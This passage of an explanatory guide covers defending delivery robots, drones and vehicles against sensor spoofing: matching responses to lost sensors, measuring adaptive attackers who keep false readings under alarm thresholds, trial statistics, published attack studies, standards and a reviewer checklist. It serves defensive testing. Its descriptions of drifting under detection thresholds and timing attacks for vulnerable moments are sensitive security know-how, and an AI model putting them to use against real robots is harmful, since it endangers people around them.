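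Raising the threshold would make such stops harder to provoke, but it would also let other attacks cause larger errors before the check fails. A better approach is to match the response to what the robot has lost. A delivery robot with a false GNSS position can continue slowly on map-matching and wheel odometry within its error budget, and stop only when the remaining sensors no longer support safe movement.

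An attacker can also try to make the robot reject a correct sensor. In the vehicle with GNSS and map-matching, blinding the lidar would remove map-matching and leave GNSS as the only source of absolute position. If the attacker then spoofed GNSS, only the motion sensors could reveal it, and a slow drift can evade them. The take-over effect described earlier has a similar result without an attack on the lidar.

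The robot should count its remaining position sources each time it excludes one. If only one source of absolute position remains, the robot should start the time budget from when two sources last agreed on its position, even if the remaining source looks normal. It should also keep recording the excluded sensor's readings. If a landmark later confirms those readings, the robot can bring that sensor back and exclude the one it had kept.

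## Testing whether the defence works

A designer should test a robot's checks and responses together, because even a check that works well can trigger a response too late. The tests should measure how much harm an attacker can still do and how often the defence interrupts normal work. Suppose a delivery robot has GNSS, lidar map-matching, wheel odometry and an IMU, and leaves the pavement if it strays more than 0.5 metres from its path.

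### Defining the attacker and recording normal operation

The designer first lists which sensors the attacker can reach, how many at once, from what distance and for how long. The delivery robot's attacker might be able to forge satellite signals and blind the lidar from the roadside, but not open the housing or edit the map. Xiao and colleagues provide a useful template by rating attacks on their range, the knowledge they require, and the cost and size of the equipment.

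The description should also cover what the attacker knows about the defence. If anyone can buy the robot, the safest assumption is that the attacker has bought one and measured its thresholds.

The designer also has to record the exact hardware, software version and settings, because any of them can change the result. *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of the flight program ArduPilot, mostly in simulation. A magnetic attack on the drone's compass did no visible harm with version 4.3.5, made the drone lose height with version 3.6.0 and crashed it with version 3.2.1. A defence therefore needs retesting after every major software update.

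Next, the designer runs the robot without any attack and records how many deliveries it completes, how far it strays and how often each check fails. These runs should include tall buildings, rain and loose ground, where sensors that are working correctly are most likely to disagree.

### Starting with simple attacks

Simple attacks include a constant offset, a sudden jump, a slow drift, added noise and a complete loss of signal. Designers apply each one to a single sensor, then to every combination of sensors that the attacker can reach. Inserting the false readings in software is quick and safe but does not reproduce the side effects of a real signal, so some tests need physical signals. Designers usually run these tests in a shielded room, since most countries prohibit broadcasting false satellite signals without a permit.

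Wind or wheel slip can take a robot off course even without an attack. RVProber, a test program by Kim and colleagues, therefore simulates each case once with the attack and once without, and measures the attack's effect as the difference between the two. Two real runs are never identical, so a designer testing a real robot should alternate normal and attacked runs and do several of each.

For every run, the designer should record how long the alarm took to sound after the attack began, how far the robot strayed from its path and whether it finished its delivery. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, also call for measuring how long recovery takes and how much performance drops from simulation to reality. Counting detected attacks is not enough, because the defence has failed if the robot detects an attack but rolls into the road before it stops,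 while an undetected attack that moves it 5 centimetres does no harm.

### Why a detection rate says little

A detection rate depends on which attacks the tester chose. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues demonstrated this in a room-sized water-treatment plant in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016). One stage adds acid to the water to keep its pH near 7, and a pH below 5 would damage the filters and pipes. The researchers altered readings on the plant's network, which is tampering rather than sensor spoofing, but the check receives false readings in either case.

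Their check compared the readings with a linear model of the plant and added up the differences over time. It detected every attack in the first series. They then tested an adaptive attacker, who knew the model, the check and the alarm threshold, and kept each false reading just close enough to the model's prediction to pass. Against a linear model, this attacker needed less than three minutes to push the pH below 5 without raising an alarm.

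The detection rate for such an attacker is zero at any threshold, because the attacker responds to a lower threshold with a smaller attack. It therefore cannot show which of two defences is better. Urbina and colleagues instead plot two other quantities against each other:

- **Mean time between false alarms**, on the horizontal axis. The tester divides the length of a run without attacks by the number of alarms in it.
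- **Largest undetected deviation**, on the vertical axis. This is how far an attacker can push the chosen quantity per unit of time without raising an alarm.

Plotting harm against the number of false alarms gives one point for each threshold, and these points form a curve. A defence whose curve lies below another's allows less harm for the same number of false alarms.

The mean time is easier to interpret than a false-alarm percentage, which means little without the number of checks per hour.

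### A worked comparison of two checks

Suppose the delivery robot receives one GNSS position a second and predicts each position from the last one it accepted. Its first check rejects any single reading with a residual above 0.3 metres. An attacker can still add almost 0.3 metres every second, which makes the position almost 18 metres wrong after a minute.

Its other check is a cumulative sum, like the one in the lane-marking check described earlier, with an allowance of 0.1 metres and a threshold of 0.5 metres. Without raising an alarm, the attacker can add 0.6 metres in the first reading and 0.1 metres in each later one, a total of 6.5 metres after a minute. If both checks raise one false alarm a day, the cumulative sum is the better choice for attacks that last a minute.

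However, it is worse in the first second, when it lets through a jump of 0.6 metres, enough to put the robot off the pavement. The single-reading check would allow only 0.3 metres. Running both checks together prevents the larger jump but still allows 6.5 metres in a minute, so the robot also has to compare GNSS with map-matching.

Urbina and colleagues found the same advantage for cumulative checks in a water tank that an attacker tried to overflow. The cumulative check prevented a spill at a threshold that gave about 170 minutes between false alarms. The single-reading check prevented one only at very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. The 170-minute figure is a rough estimate because it is based on only about three alarms in an eight-hour normal run.

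No single test setting is best for measuring both false alarms and the effects of attacks. Recordings of normal operation give the most realistic false alarms, but they can't be used to test how the robot reacts to an attack. Simulation allows any attack, including ones that would break real equipment, but its false alarms are less realistic. A physical test system is moderately good for measuring both. Urbina and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found none that had used all three.

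The measure is based on an attacker who makes the largest possible change at each step, but a more patient strategy might do more harm in the long run. It also doesn't cover attackers who don't mind being detected, so the tester has to measure separately how much harm the robot can do between the alarm and a safe stop.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a check detects all 20 attacks in 20 trials. If its true miss rate is *p*, the probability of 20 detections in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The largest miss rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

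1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

If a check detects all 20 attacks in a test, it could still miss up to about 14% of attacks, at 95% confidence. This limit applies to the joint-sensor check that detected a printed patch in all 20 robot-arm trials. If a check misses one of the 20 attacks, the limit rises to about 22%.

| Trials, all with a detection | Miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
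| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. If a tester records 2,000 camera images on 20 drives, the images from each drive share the same weather, road and lighting, so they may provide little more evidence than 20 independent trials. The limit also applies only to the attack tested, so 299 detections of a sudden jump give no limit for a slow drift.

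Measuring the false alarm rate takes long tests for the same reason. If false alarms occur at random at a constant rate, a run with no false alarms shows, at 95% confidence, only that the mean time between them is at least a third of the length of the run. To support a claim of at most one false alarm per 100 hours on average, the robot has to run for about 300 hours without one.

Small tests can also miss harm to the robot's task. Suppose the robot completes 19 of 20 deliveries without an attack and 16 of 20 under attack. Even if the attack had no effect, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about a third of the time. The result therefore does not show that the attack does harm or that the defence prevents it.

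### What researchers have tested

Most published tests cover one sensor at a time. Of the 48 studies of road-vehicle perception that Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed, 41 tested attacks on the sensors' input and only 6 tested attacks on fusion. Most used simulation or recorded data, and only some added physical tests. Sixteen studies proposed defences that rely on several sensors, often without evidence that fusion would stop the attack in question. The survey by Zhang and colleagues also includes few fusion tests, with 4 among 59 attacks.

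Tests on complete moving vehicles are less common, and most leave out part of the attack. Of the tests described earlier, the closed-road drive in *The Ghost Navigator* used no real satellite spoofing, and the frustum attack's laser test used a stationary lidar.

The list of published attacks is also incomplete. In 2022, Xu and colleagues traced how a false reading could travel through a robotic vehicle's software and counted 103 possible attacks. Earlier work had demonstrated 26 of them, so by that count, testing a robot against every published attack would have covered only about a quarter. The researchers judged that most of the other 77 would need only techniques similar to known ones.

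These reviews offer less evidence on robots controlled by a single learned model. Xu's and Zhang's surveys exclude such robots, and the review by Khan, Islam and Hasan covers only road vehicles. Much of the evidence on robots of this kind comes from individual studies with 10 or 20 real trials per condition.

Overall, the published tests are good evidence that a weakness exists, but much weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed on the road or that a defence would stop it.

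### How hard the attacks are in practice

Kim and colleagues tested six types of attack on drones and other robotic vehicles. The attacks targeted GNSS, motion sensors, compasses, data links and downward-facing cameras. Each type was tested in the form that earlier researchers had demonstrated and in a worst-case form, such as sound that disturbs every IMU at once. Six of these 12 attacks failed when the team first tried to reproduce them.

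An attack needed an average of 4.4 conditions to succeed, many of which the original papers had not reported. The conditions concerned the type of vehicle, its sensors, control program, software version, flight mode and settings, and the surroundings. For example, a sound attack that crashed a drone had no effect on a rover, which does not have to balance. Once the researchers had met the conditions and tuned the attacks, 11 of the 12 succeeded.

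The outcome of one outdoor test with real signals depended on the vehicle's receiver and software settings. The researchers sent false GPS signals to the vehicle, but its position estimate did not move. Its receiver also used other satellite systems, and its IMU readings did not match the false motion. The attack worked only after they fitted a GPS-only receiver and set the software to rely more on GPS and less on the IMU.

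They then searched 30,059 logs from real users to see how common such conditions are. The two conditions for the GPS attack held in 60.8% of the logs, and the average across the attacks was 57.08%. These figures describe how users had set up their vehicles and don't measure the share open to attack today, because nobody has demonstrated the worst-case attacks physically and an attacker would still have to get within range. People who publish their logs may also differ from other users.

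The developers of three open-source control programs doubted that the attacks were a real threat. They told Kim and colleagues that newer circuit boards and well-tuned filters could counter them, and that the problem was for hardware designers to solve. The results partly support this view. When an attack affected one or two of a drone's three gyroscopes, the software switched to an unaffected one and the drone recovered. But four attacks succeeded because of design flaws in the fail-safe software, which better hardware would not correct.

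### Average moments and chosen moments

A sceptic can argue that most laboratory attacks would fail against a moving robot, because the attacker has to keep a signal on the target, the control loop suppresses many brief errors, and other sensors correct the rest. Xiao and colleagues add that researchers tend to choose assumptions that favour the attacker, which may exaggerate the danger. The six failed reproductions fit this view.

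An attacker can wait for a good moment, which is why FusionRipper did so much better than an attack that used a constant offset. Kim and colleagues point out that GPS spoofing is also easier near buildings, which block the real satellite signals.

Suppose the delivery robot is vulnerable during 5% of minutes, at random. An attack in any one minute then has a 5% chance of success. An attacker who follows the robot for an hour and can recognise a vulnerable minute has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one. An average success rate is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk from accidental interference, but it can greatly understate the risk from a deliberate attack.

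A designer should give full credit for obstacles to an attack that are always present. If an attack works only from 10 centimetres away, waiting does not help an attacker at the roadside. Obstacles that come and go, such as a confident position estimate, deserve little credit because an attacker can wait until they disappear. Recordings of normal operation show when the robot is least certain, and the adaptive tests should take place at those moments.

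### What regulations and standards require

UN Regulation 155 applies to cars and other road vehicles in the countries that have adopted it. It requires the manufacturer to run an approved system for managing cybersecurity risks, assess the risks to each vehicle type and test the protections before the type is approved. Its list of threats includes forged GNSS messages and interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, but it does not prescribe a spoofing test with a particular signal, distance, number of trials or pass mark. The manufacturer chooses the tests, and the approval authority or its technical service checks a sample, focusing mainly on high risks.

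ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, describes the engineering process behind such an assessment, from analysing threats to checking that the protections work. Manufacturers often use it to support approval under Regulation 155. It does not require particular technical solutions or include a standard spoofing test.

ISO 10218 covers the safety of industrial robots and the workplaces built around them, but not delivery robots or drones. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety, but it does not appear to prescribe a sensor-spoofing test.

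Compliance with any of the three is therefore not enough to show that a robot resists spoofing. A reviewer also has to ask which attacks the manufacturer tested. Component documents are unlikely to provide the missing evidence. Xiao and colleagues note that sensor makers mainly test accuracy with the signals a sensor is meant to measure, and that datasheets do not list how it responds to other signals.

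### A reviewer's checklist

**Attacker and robot**

1. Which sensors can the attacker reach, how many at once, and from what distance?
2. Does the attacker in the tests know the checks and their thresholds?
3. Which sensors share a physical principle, power supply, clock, map or mounting place?
4. Do the hardware, software version and settings in the tests match the robot on sale?

**Normal operation**

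5. How many hours did the robot run without an attack, and in what conditions?
6. What was the mean time between false alarms, and how many alarms does that figure rest on?

**Attacks**

7. Did the tests include jumps, constant offsets, slow drifts and loss of signal, on single sensors and on combinations?
8. Did someone design an attack specifically to pass the checks, and run it when the robot was least certain?
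9. How far could an undetected attacker push the robot, and is that less than the distance that causes harm?
10. Which results come from simulation, recorded data, false readings inserted in software, or real signals on a moving robot?

**Response**

11. How far did the robot travel between the start of the attack and a safe state?
12. Can an attacker stop the robot repeatedly, or make it reject a correct sensor?
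13. What does the robot require before it trusts a sensor again?

**Strength of the evidence**

14. How many independent trials support each rate, and what miss rate do they leave possible?
15. Did anyone other than the defence's designers repeat the tests?
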